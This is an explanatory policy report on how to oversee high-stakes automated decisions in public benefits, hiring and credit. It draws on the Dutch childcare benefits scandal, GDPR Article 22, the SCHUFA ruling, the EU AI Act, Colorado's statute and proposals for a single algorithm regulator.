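# Designing oversight of high-stakes automated decisions in public services, employment and credit

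## What automated decisions are and who oversees them now

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially shapes. The software may apply fixed rules, a statistical formula, or a machine-learning model trained on past cases. Public agencies use such software to award benefits and look for fraud, employers use it to sort job applications, and lenders use it to grant or refuse credit. A decision is high-stakes when it affects a person's income, work, credit, essential services or legal status, as most decisions in those fields do.

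The words "materially shapes" matter because many organisations treat a decision as the work of their staff as long as an employee signs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, disagrees. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it argues that a recommendation already rests on intermediate choices about which data count and what to infer from them, and that an employee who accepts it mainly because a machine produced it has made the process automated again. The EDPS does not call every recommendation tool an automated decision system, but where staff rely heavily on the output, it wants the organisation to presume automation and add safeguards accordingly. Its definition also includes systems that run on predefined rules and contain no AI. Including them is sensible, because Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed welfare recipients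 by using simple averages of their yearly income to raise debts against them.

### From data to outcome

In an automated decision, someone collects data, software turns it into a score or a yes or no, and a threshold determines the consequence of that result. An employee may look at the file before the consequence takes effect. A single party rarely controls all these steps. The vendor builds or sells the system. The deployer is the department, employer or lender that uses it to make decisions. The caseworker, or in other settings the recruiter or loan officer, handles the individual file.

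The Dutch childcare benefit is an unusually well-documented example of how benefit claims are processed, because the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the process in detail in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority's benefits office administered the benefit, which about 583,000 households received. A parent entered the details of the claim, and the office's system added data from the population register, calculated the amount and drafted an award. Once a month the system converted the waiting drafts into formal decisions and queued the advance payments. For most parents, no official looked at the claim at this stage.

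Before the monthly run, the office selected a limited number of drafts for closer examination, partly using a risk classification model. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. A scorecard gave points to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare location, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff told the authority that the 100 highest-scoring applications in a month went to caseworkers. The office itself said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8 by hand and added the highest-scoring applications below that threshold.

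A caseworker then reviewed the file and could phone or write to the parent to ask for evidence. Payment could be delayed in the meantime. The caseworker could not see which indicators had produced the score. The benefits office, as deployer, controlled the model and the threshold, the social affairs ministry controlled the conditions for the benefit, and the caseworker controlled only the last check.

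In hiring, the vendor usually has a larger part. The employer writes the job description and sets the knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant holds a driving licence. The vendor's software sorts the contents of each CV into standard fields and ranks applicants by how closely they match the description or resemble people the employer hired before. Some employers add a test or a recorded interview that another vendor's software scores. A recruiter reads the ranked list from the top, stops at some point, and puts forward candidates for the hiring manager to choose from. A human therefore chooses who is hired, but nobody considered and rejected the applicants below the point where the recruiter stopped. The employer controls the criteria and how far down the list its staff read, while the vendor controls the ranking method, which the employer often cannot inspect.

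Lenders have scored applicants statistically for decades, and their process is the most settled of the three sectors. The applicant states income and debts, and the lender obtains a file from a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's repayment histories. A scorecard converts these data into an estimated probability of default. Software approves or refuses the clear cases using cut-offs set by the lender, and an underwriter (an employee who assesses loans by hand) decides the cases in between. The lender may build the scorecard itself, buy it from a vendor, or use a ready-made score from the bureau. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bureau that produces such a score is itself making an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

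### Human and institutional oversight

Human oversight means that a person checks or can override a system's output in individual cases. The EDPS asks for at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It warns that adding such a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Institutional oversight means the bodies and procedures that decide whether an organisation may use a system, inspect the system and order changes.

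A good caseworker can help a single claimant but has little chance of noticing that the model refers foreign parents for manual review more often than others, because the files arrive one at a time and the pattern is visible only in the aggregate. An inspector can find that pattern, but finding it does not help a parent whose payment stopped last week.

Reviewing individual decisions is easily confused with overseeing the whole system, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) arguably confuses the two. Its examples of failed human oversight include the algorithm that Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. More reviewers of individual grades would not have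 replaced the missing safeguard, a body that could tell Ofqual to stop.

Plenty of institutions already have some say over automated decisions. Their names and powers vary by country, but the pattern across Europe is roughly this:

| Body | Where it has a say | What it examines | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Benefits, jobs, loans | Whether a decision, or the rule behind it, was lawful | Wait for someone to sue; mostly see one file at a time |
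| Ombudsmen | Benefits; loans where a financial ombudsman exists | Whether an organisation treated people fairly | Can usually only make recommendations to public bodies |
| Government auditors | Benefits | Spending and internal controls, including software | No general access to private employers or lenders |
| Data protection authorities | Benefits, jobs, loans | Use of personal data, including profiling | Harsh rules can do harm without any breach of data law |
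| Equality bodies | Benefits, jobs, loans | Discrimination on protected grounds | Powers to obtain data differ widely |
| Labour inspectorates | Jobs | Employers' compliance with labour law | Attend mainly to people already in work |
| Financial supervisors | Loans | Lenders' soundness, risk models and treatment of borrowers | Vendors may fall outside their remit |

Many of these bodies are sectoral regulators, which supervise one field regardless of the technology its firms use. Others, chiefly data protection authorities, work across fields but each examine one kind of violation. On paper, a Dutch parent claiming childcare benefit had the protection of courts, an ombudsman, auditors and a data protection authority, with parliament above them.

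### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefit and demanded back what it had paid, sometimes thousands of euros. The scale became clear mainly through the compensation scheme. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the scheme had recognised 43,753 of them as harmed, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The scheme awarded those 43,753 parents about €40,400 each on average, with a minimum of €30,000. By then the main scheme had paid out more than €1.7 billion, the government told the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

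The figure of 43,753 is disputed and is best read as the number of people the state has accepted as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The responsible state secretary rejected this claim in July in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that old mailing records show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent answered. She also declined to reopen the assessments, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled.

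The risk model was responsible for less of this than the phrase "algorithm scandal" suggests, but it still had serious faults. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, this indicator was worth either 8 points or minus 1, and the director of the benefits office told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk. The director also pointed out that nationality alone could not produce a high score. But a foreign parent's eligibility depended on lawful residence, for which the model had no indicator. The authority concluded that the office could have used less intrusive data, and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

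A high score, however, led only to a delayed payment and often a request for documents. The financial ruin came from the rules applied afterwards. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, examined an "all or nothing" approach, under which a parent could lose the entire benefit for a long period because of a flaw in the paperwork. A finding of intent or gross negligence then barred the parent from a repayment plan. Other parents came under suspicion without any score, through group investigations of suspected organised fraud, in which officials accepted the risk of catching honest families. The compensation figures also don't separate out the parents harmed by the model. The state secretary's letter lists five criteria for bias in an individual case, which include stopping the benefit without individual assessment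 and demanding too many documents, but not selection by the risk model.

The overseers' failures began with the law. In 2004 the Council of State, in its role as the government's legal adviser, recommended a hardship clause that would let the benefits office depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing, in the inquiry's paraphrase, that an office with so many payments to make had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament considered the clause but passed the law without it. By August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry were warning that recovering benefits in full punished unwitting parents heavily, but the practice continued.

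Parents who went to court mostly got no help. The administrative courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019, although the inquiry judged that the law had never required such a harsh application. The courts had the power to stop the worst of it but did not. Stopping it required no knowledge of code, because the question before them was whether the approach was proportionate.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on several hundred families, finding that the tax authority had put them in an impossible position for a long time. The government treated the case as isolated and already resolved. In February 2018 the ombudsman opened a second investigation, into the risk profiles used to select claims, but he dropped it that December.

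In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip that the benefits office kept lists of Dutch parents' second nationalities and checked foreigners more often, and it asked the tax authority about this. In July 2017 the tax authority answered that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. Both statements were untrue, and the director of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that the reply had been incorrect or incomplete. The first evidence against the reply came from papers that the tax authority had sent the ombudsman for an investigation he abandoned. The data protection authority requested these papers, which showed that second nationalities were still in the system. Inspectors then visited the office and looked at the screens. In January 2020 the system still held the second nationality of 110,000 Dutch citizens,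 of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

The authority's chair said at the presentation of the report that the tax service had misled the investigators several times, according to the trade publication Nextens (*Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). The fine followed on 25 November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021), more than four and a half years after the first tip. It was €2.75 million, according to the trade magazine Computable.

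Even the successful investigations were limited in scope. The data protection authority examined the use of nationality in childcare benefit but not in other benefits. The central government's audit service found in 2020 that the model used nationality, but left it to the data protection authority to decide whether this was lawful. The parliamentary inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles and blacklists. The inquiry did find that ministries had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information, which partly explains why the legislature was slow to notice the effects of its own law.

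### Why some propose oversight across sectors

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers all three settings. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. The stand-alone high-risk systems listed in its Annex III include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, select job applicants or evaluate creditworthiness. Vendors of these systems, whom the Act calls providers, must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, and deployers have duties of their own. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, most of which do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use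 before that date is subject to these duties only if its design later changes significantly, but vendors and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The AI Act sets common rules but leaves each country much of the choice of who enforces them. Some proposals would create a central regulator with power over automated decisions in every sector. Others prefer a coordinating office that supports and aligns the existing regulators without taking over their enforcement powers. Both approaches respond to the fact that regulators in different sectors face similar systems. The Dutch risk model assigns points to each indicator and applies a cut-off, as a credit scorecard does, and a tool that ranks CVs by their resemblance to past hires also relies on learning from old cases. A flaw such as a proxy for ethnicity can occur in any of them,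 and a test that detects it in one can often be adapted for another. Some vendors also serve all three markets. The American credit bureau Equifax sells employment and income records to lenders, to employers who screen applicants and to agencies that check eligibility for benefits. An error in those records can lead to one person being refused both a loan and a job, and the bodies that hear about each refusal may never share what they learn.

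People who can examine a model's training data and test its errors are scarce and expensive, and a labour inspectorate or small equality body may be unable to hire even one. Pooling these experts would let several bodies use the same team. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems at European level, enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This suggests that the EU legislature is also concerned about the shortage, though it doesn't show how large the shortage is.

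The Dutch case supports part of this argument. It is good evidence that bodies with narrow remits can each have information about part of a problem for years, and the papers that passed from one investigation to another show how much a routine exchange might have helped. The amended AI Act provides for a similar exchange by letting bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documentation on an AI system from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the vendor or deployer where necessary. The Dutch case offers no evidence about shared vendors, since it concerned a single office. It also gives reason not to expect too much from a new regulator. In July 2017 the right authority asked the tax office the right question and got a false answer, and a central regulator that relied on written replies would have received the same one.

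## Deciding which decisions to cover

An overseer, whether one body or several, needs to define which decisions it covers. Deployers have to know whether the rules apply to a tool they are about to buy, and the overseer has to be able to handle everything it covers. Lawmakers and scholars have defined coverage by the degree of automation, a list of uses, the effect on the person, and a regulator's finding that one kind of tool matters enough to include. The choice matters because the same software can be covered under one test but not another.

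### By degree of automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions according to how automated they are. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right works as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A deployer may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

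This test targets decisions where nobody would notice an absurd result. It applies in every sector and to every technique, including fixed rules. Its weak point is the word "solely", because a deployer can avoid the test by adding a person. Europe's data protection authorities foresaw this, and their 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Britain loosened its own version in February 2026 and now permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

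A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the German court that heard her appeal referred the question to the Court of Justice.

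The Court treated the score itself as the automated decision, relying on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not have the information. A bureau in SCHUFA's position must therefore fit one of the exceptions or stop producing such scores.

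The scope of the ruling is less certain. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. A bank that approves half of its low-scoring applicants after looking at their files would be a much harder case. So to know whether Article 22 covers a score, an inspector has to find out how lenders use it, possibly lender by lender.

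In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber and fined it €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL, says the case began in 2020 with a complaint from a human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because no human took part in them, and the effect was significant because a blocked driver cannot earn.

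Uber plans to appeal. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The dispute over permanent deactivations is therefore about what Uber's staff did between 2018 and 2022. Because the authority found no human involvement at all, the case gives deployers little guidance on how much would have been enough.

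### By listed use

The AI Act avoids that question by listing purposes. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI used to recruit people, including tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers AI used to decide on promotion and dismissal, to allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits, and to monitor performance. Point 5 covers AI used by or for public authorities to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers AI that evaluates creditworthiness or sets a credit score, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud.

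A list is useful because a deployer can check it before buying a system. An employer does not have to estimate how closely its recruiters will follow a ranking, because ranking applicants is on the list either way. The Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. But this exemption is not available for systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics. A tool that scores applicants is therefore covered, however many recruiters look at its output.

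Lists of covered uses go out of date, though. The European Commission may add uses of comparable risk within the fields that Annex III of the EU AI Act already names, but adding a new field requires new legislation. The list also applies only to AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A program that only executes rules written by people is not covered, whatever its purpose. The duties for listed systems start only in December 2027, so no authority has yet had to defend these boundaries in an enforcement case.

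### By effect on the person

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines its scope by what is at stake for the person. It regulates technology used in a "consequential decision", which is broadly a decision about someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. The bill covers any technology, whether or not it is AI, that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.

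The law covers a tool only if it "materially influences" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. This test roughly matches how people experience automated decisions, because an applicant who loses a job to a ranking doesn't care whether a manager confirmed it. The test is vaguer than a list, so the legislature tried to clarify it by excluding calculators, databases, spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning, advertising, and activities relating to fraud prevention.

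Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and it will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaced a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems that Colorado never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

The law may have little force even in January. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined in its support. The state's Attorney General then agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the pause is not a judgment on the merits. But only the Attorney General can enforce the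 new law's duties, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue, so nobody can compel a deployer to comply while the pause lasts.

The meaning of "materially influence" is also still under negotiation. The Attorney General's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 contain a presumption about when a tool has such influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that the presumption should be narrowed to match the statute. A presumption is attractive to deployers because it replaces an argument about degrees of influence with something close to a rule. But it will also cover some tools that staff treat as only one minor factor among many, and the Chamber's objection is strongest for those tools.

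### By a regulator's finding

Alex Engler would let regulators decide case by case, after looking at the evidence. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, an American think tank, he proposed a legal label called the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC). A federal agency could attach it to a whole category of tools, such as software that analyses CVs, regardless of who makes them or whether they use AI. The label would let the agency write binding rules for that category. To apply it, the agency would have to show that the category meets three criteria:

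- Risk of harm: the tools can endanger access to health care, equal opportunity in matters such as employment, housing and credit, or access to essential services.
- Extent of impact: taken together, the tools affect more than a set number of US residents, or more than 25% of a specific population, such as an occupation or a group protected by discrimination law.
- Existing authority: the tools make determinations, or affect processes, that the agency already regulates.

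Engler leaves the set number open but suggests that something like 500,000 people would capture many of the categories that have caused national concern. The 25% alternative matters for smaller groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400,000 people work in an occupation and that three vendors' CV-ranking tools have assessed 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000 of them, with no overlap. Together the tools have assessed 120,000 people, which is far below 500,000 but is 30% of the occupation, so the category passes on coverage. No single vendor would have passed, since the largest reaches only 12.5%.

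The category would fail if 30,000 of those workers had been through two of the tools, because the tools would then have affected only 90,000 different people, or 22.5%. It would also fail if the agency defined the occupation more broadly, to include 600,000 workers, while the tools still affected the same 120,000 (20%). An agency therefore needs records from every vendor before it can establish that it may regulate any of them, which is one reason Engler also wants agencies to have investigative powers.

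Requiring a finding of this kind means that an agency that knows the field studies the tools before it writes rules for them. The agency can also add a new category without waiting for the legislature, and new kinds of tools from small companies stay free of the rules until they spread. The disadvantage is delay. Engler acknowledges that the approach lags behind new tools by design, and he cites a government review of sixteen American rulemakings that took four years on average. The thresholds also measure how many people a category affects but not how badly, so a rarely used tool that severely harms most of the people it affects could stay below both.

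CASC is aimed at commercial systems. It would cover government tools only where an agency bought them from a private company, and Engler points to other policies for other government tools. On its own, CASC would be a poor choice for someone worried mainly about automated welfare decisions.

### Three tools under the four tests

Three simple tools serve as examples. A benefits agency has written a calculator that applies a fixed formula to income and household size and sends out the award without an official seeing it. An employer uses a vendor's machine-learning tool to rank 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 CVs. A credit bureau sells a score to banks that refuse nearly everyone below a cut-off.

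| Test | Benefits calculator | CV-ranking tool | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation (GDPR Article 22) | Covered; lawful if legislation authorises it with safeguards | Arguable | Covered, because the banks draw strongly on it |
| Listed use (AI Act, Annex III) | Not covered, because fixed rules are not AI | Covered by point 4 | Covered by point 5 if the scoring method counts as AI |
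| Effect on the person (Colorado) | Uncertain | Covered | Covered |
| Regulator's finding (CASC) | Not covered, because the agency built it | Covered if an agency shows that the category meets the criteria | Covered if an agency shows that the category meets the criteria |

The calculator, the simplest of the three tools, has the weakest coverage. It decides eligibility for a public benefit, which should bring it under Colorado's law, but the law excludes "calculators" without defining the word. A court would probably take the word to mean desk calculators and not software that determines a family's income, though the agency could argue that the exclusion covers its software. The law also imposes its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", and its definitions don't settle whether a state agency is one. Only Article 22 clearly applies. In practice it would require safeguards rather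 than prevent the automation, since governments can usually pass legislation to permit it.

Article 22 is the difficult test for the CV-ranking tool. The employer will argue that a recruiter chose whom to interview, but that is true only of the 50 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read. The other 950 were rejected because of their rank alone. The reasoning in SCHUFA fits their case well, because a low rank leads to rejection as reliably as a low score led to refusal of credit, and here too one company produces the result and another acts on it. This argument should succeed where recruiters never read below a certain rank. But the Court of Justice was ruling on credit, and an employer whose recruiters sometimes read lower-ranked CVs would have a reasonable counterargument.

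The tests give largely the same result for the credit score. Under the AI Act, the doubt concerns older scorecards, which often use ordinary regression, a statistical method that lenders used long before anyone called it AI. Lawyers dispute whether such a scorecard "infers" in the Act's sense. The definition leaves room to argue that a bank could avoid the high-risk category by keeping a cruder model, though that would be an odd result. A widely sold score would easily pass CASC's threshold of 500,000. Covering it would also meet a need that Engler identifies, because credit score vendors are technically outside the American law against lending discrimination.

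### How a boundary fails

Rules that apply only to AI miss simple software such as the income averaging behind Australia's Robodebt scheme. The ADM+S Centre's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), a submission by a group of researchers to the Australian government's consultation on automated decisions, objected that the government was concentrating on AI-based systems and asked for standards covering all technical systems in the public sector. The objection is right. Limiting rules to AI also encourages evasion, because a deployer could copy a learned model's behaviour into a fixed table of points and argue that the table is not AI, even though the effect on a person refused a benefit would be the same.

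Exemptions for fraud detection create a similar gap. Annex III excludes fraud detection from its credit entry, and Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention generally. Telling applicants exactly what triggers suspicion helps dishonest ones avoid it, which is a good reason to keep some details from the public but a weak one for keeping the whole system from an inspector. A deployer under Colorado's law could plausibly describe a system like the Dutch risk model or Uber's deactivation software as fraud prevention.

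If a rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, a deployer can avoid it by adding a nominal human sign-off, such as an employee with an "approve" button and a queue too long to read. New York City's hiring law ran into a version of this problem by letting employers judge how much their own staff's discretion counted. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is a good starting point for distinguishing real review from nominal review. It requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. The Colorado General Assembly wrote this definition for reviews that people request after an adverse outcome, but it would work equally well for deciding which decisions a rule covers.

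An overseer still has to check what reviewers do in practice. Suppose reviewers accept 990 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations. The agreement rate alone proves little, because reviewers should usually agree with an accurate tool. But if logs also show that they spend 30 seconds on each case and rarely open the applicant's documents, the overseer has good grounds to treat the decisions as automated.

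Broad rules fail because they give the overseer too much to review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, an analysis of American state bills from 2021, cites a New Jersey bill that covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making". That wording would probably have included software that estimates hourly highway traffic in order to close lanes. Each such tool might then need an impact assessment that someone would have to read.

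Colorado's law is narrower, because it applies only to decisions about individuals that involve personal data, but it still covers seven large fields across a whole state. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 to implement it, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The department has other staff, and a large part of that year falls before the law takes effect. Even so, one person working 0.4 of full time cannot examine more than a handful of systems. Critics complain that the law covers too little. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries likely to use such tools are exempt.

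Much of this difficulty comes from using a single boundary for every duty. If coverage triggers an expensive assessment, lawmakers come under pressure to exempt whole industries, and simple or low-profile tools go unnoticed. A better design would base the outer boundary on the decision's effect on the person, whatever the technology, and attach only light duties to it, such as keeping records and telling people that software was involved. Heavier duties would apply to listed uses and to decisions without real human review, and a regulator could add other categories by making a finding. Engler similarly proposes pairing CASC with a few universal requirements, including disclosure and non-discrimination. Deployers would have a second threshold to dispute, but a mistake there would leave a tool with too few duties rather than none.

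## Setting up a single regulator

Once lawmakers have decided which decisions to cover, they could give enforcement to a central regulator. Andrew Tutt made the fullest early case for one in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. In the EU, Poland has come closest to creating a single new enforcer, but its commission has no general power to approve systems before use, which was the core of Tutt's plan.

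### Tutt's proposal

Tutt was mainly concerned with software that learns its own rules from data, because its makers often cannot predict when it will fail or explain the failure afterwards. In his example, a company's hiring software turns out to discriminate. The cause could be a programming error, the training data, discrimination in society that the data reflect, or chance, and a court might never find out which. Lawsuits are a poor deterrent if nobody can trace the harm, and they start only after it has happened. Tutt therefore wanted an agency to review the riskiest systems before anyone could sell them.

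His other reasons were uniformity, expertise and political independence. If each state wrote its own rules, vendors would have to follow different rules in different states. If existing federal agencies divided the work, the same program could be subject to different rules in a car and in a drone, and the agencies would not readily learn from one another. A single agency could gather scarce experts more easily than ten could. It would also need some distance from politics, because agencies tend to pursue whatever risk is in the news and neglect larger ones.

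Tutt also borrows from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's argument for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator of consumer lending. They argued that bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but put banks' profits first, while the Federal Trade Commission had the motivation but not the authority. Tutt expects a similar problem with algorithms, since many agencies would each oversee a small share of them and none would make them a priority.

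The agency would have three kinds of power. It could set standards, including classifying algorithms by complexity, setting performance requirements, and determining how coders, distributors and users share liability. It could require disclosure, ranging from a confidential check by outside experts to publication of the technical details. For the most dangerous systems, it could forbid sale until it had approved them.

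Tutt's sample standard for hiring software suggests how demanding this could be. The vendor would have to show, with 95% confidence, that the applicants its software favours do not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. This margin comes from an American guideline under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose that, in a trial, a tool selects 100 of 500 men (20%) and 90 of 500 women (18%). The women's rate is 90% of the men's, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 70%, so the vendor has not met the standard. With the same selection rates in a trial of 3,000 men and 3,000 women, the plausible range would start just above 80% and the tool would pass. Putting the burden of proof on vendors therefore makes them pay for trials large enough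 to show whether their tools meet the standard.

The proposal has a serious gap for benefits decisions. Tutt would leave most algorithms alone, and his lowest category, the "white box", consists of software that only follows predetermined instructions. The income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme would fall into that category. His examples of grave danger are power grids, surgery and cars, where failure can kill people quickly. An agency that ranked systems by technical complexity would put a simple program that stops people's benefits at the bottom of its list, and might never review it.

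Tutt's main reply to sceptics is the history of the FDA, which has a similar limitation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze chemical without testing it for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale, and it tightened the rules for trials after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Tutt hopes to get the same kind of agency for algorithms without the disasters. The history is good evidence that review before sale can catch dangerous drugs, but it gives little indication of whether review would work for software whose errors are spread thinly over many claimants.

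### Approving a benefits system

Tutt's proposal and the practice of drug regulation suggest how a benefits case would work, though Tutt does not work through one himself. Suppose a department wants to use a vendor's software to decide who is eligible for a disability benefit. The vendor and the department apply together, because the vendor knows the model and the department sets the threshold for refusal. Their application describes the intended use, the claimants, the training data, the version of the software and what caseworkers will do with its output.

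Before any trial, the regulator and the applicants agree on what the trial will measure, which drug regulators call an end point. The most important end point here is the share of eligible people whom the software would refuse. Final appeal rulings would be the best evidence of who was eligible, but they take too long, so the parties instead rely on a panel of experienced caseworkers who re-examine complete files. Comparing the software's decisions with the department's past ones would be cheaper but would count every old mistake as a correct answer.

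Say the panel re-examines 10,000 past claims and finds 6,000 of the claimants eligible. The software would have refused 180 of those 6,000 (3%), while the department's staff had refused 300 (5%). But 600 of the eligible claimants are foreign residents, and the software would have refused 60 of them (10%), whereas staff had refused 30 (5%). An application that reported only the overall refusal rates would not show that the software does worse than staff for foreign residents.

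The regulator could reject the application or send the model back for retraining. It could also approve the software on conditions, much as Tutt imagines an agency approving a driving algorithm for motorways only. A sensible condition would let the software award the benefit automatically but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. If the software proposed refusing an eligible claimant, that person would wait longer but could still receive the money, provided that caseworkers did more than confirm the refusal. The regulator would also need an end point for wrong awards, because claimants can end up in debt if the department later reclaims the money.

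After approval, the department would report appeals and corrected decisions every few months. Appeals reveal only the errors that someone contests, so the regulator would also have caseworkers re-examine a random sample of decisions. The department would have to apply again if it adopted a new version of the model or if the benefit's rules changed, although the original approval could exempt minor changes. If the department began using the software's scores to choose people for fraud investigations, that use would be untested. Tutt calls this "off-label use", after the term for prescribing a drug outside its approved purpose, and would make it subject to legal sanctions.

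### What carries over from drug regulation

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research institute that studies the power of the technology industry, examines the comparison with the FDA in detail. It draws lessons from the agency but does not treat it as a model to follow, and it thinks that asking whether AI needs its own FDA is too crude to be useful.

The lesson that transfers best is to put the burden of proof on the company. Most American enforcement against AI systems begins after journalists, outside researchers or whistleblowers have found a problem, which leaves the hardest work to people with few resources. The AI Now Institute points out that when a product needs approval before sale, the company has to produce the evidence. The company also has to document its reasoning during development, and the regulator can share what it learns with researchers and other agencies. The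 regulator has the most influence before approval, because the company cannot earn anything from the product until then. Even the FDA has a much weaker record once a drug is on the market.

Another useful lesson from drug regulation is to require evidence that a product works, as well as evidence that it is safe. In *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected efficacy. The criticism is fair and matters a great deal in hiring. A video-interview tool that scored applicants almost at random could pass a discrimination test because it treated men and women equally, yet it would still deny people jobs for no good reason.

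The comparison with drug regulation is weaker after approval. A drug stays the same from year to year, but a vendor can update software every week, and the data the software receives can change even when the software doesn't. Drug regulators can also search electronic health records for signs of harm, but no equivalent exists for automated decisions. AI systems are also often used on people who didn't buy them. A patient who develops a rash knows which drug they took, but an applicant who never hears back from an employer may not know that software was involved, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most failures.

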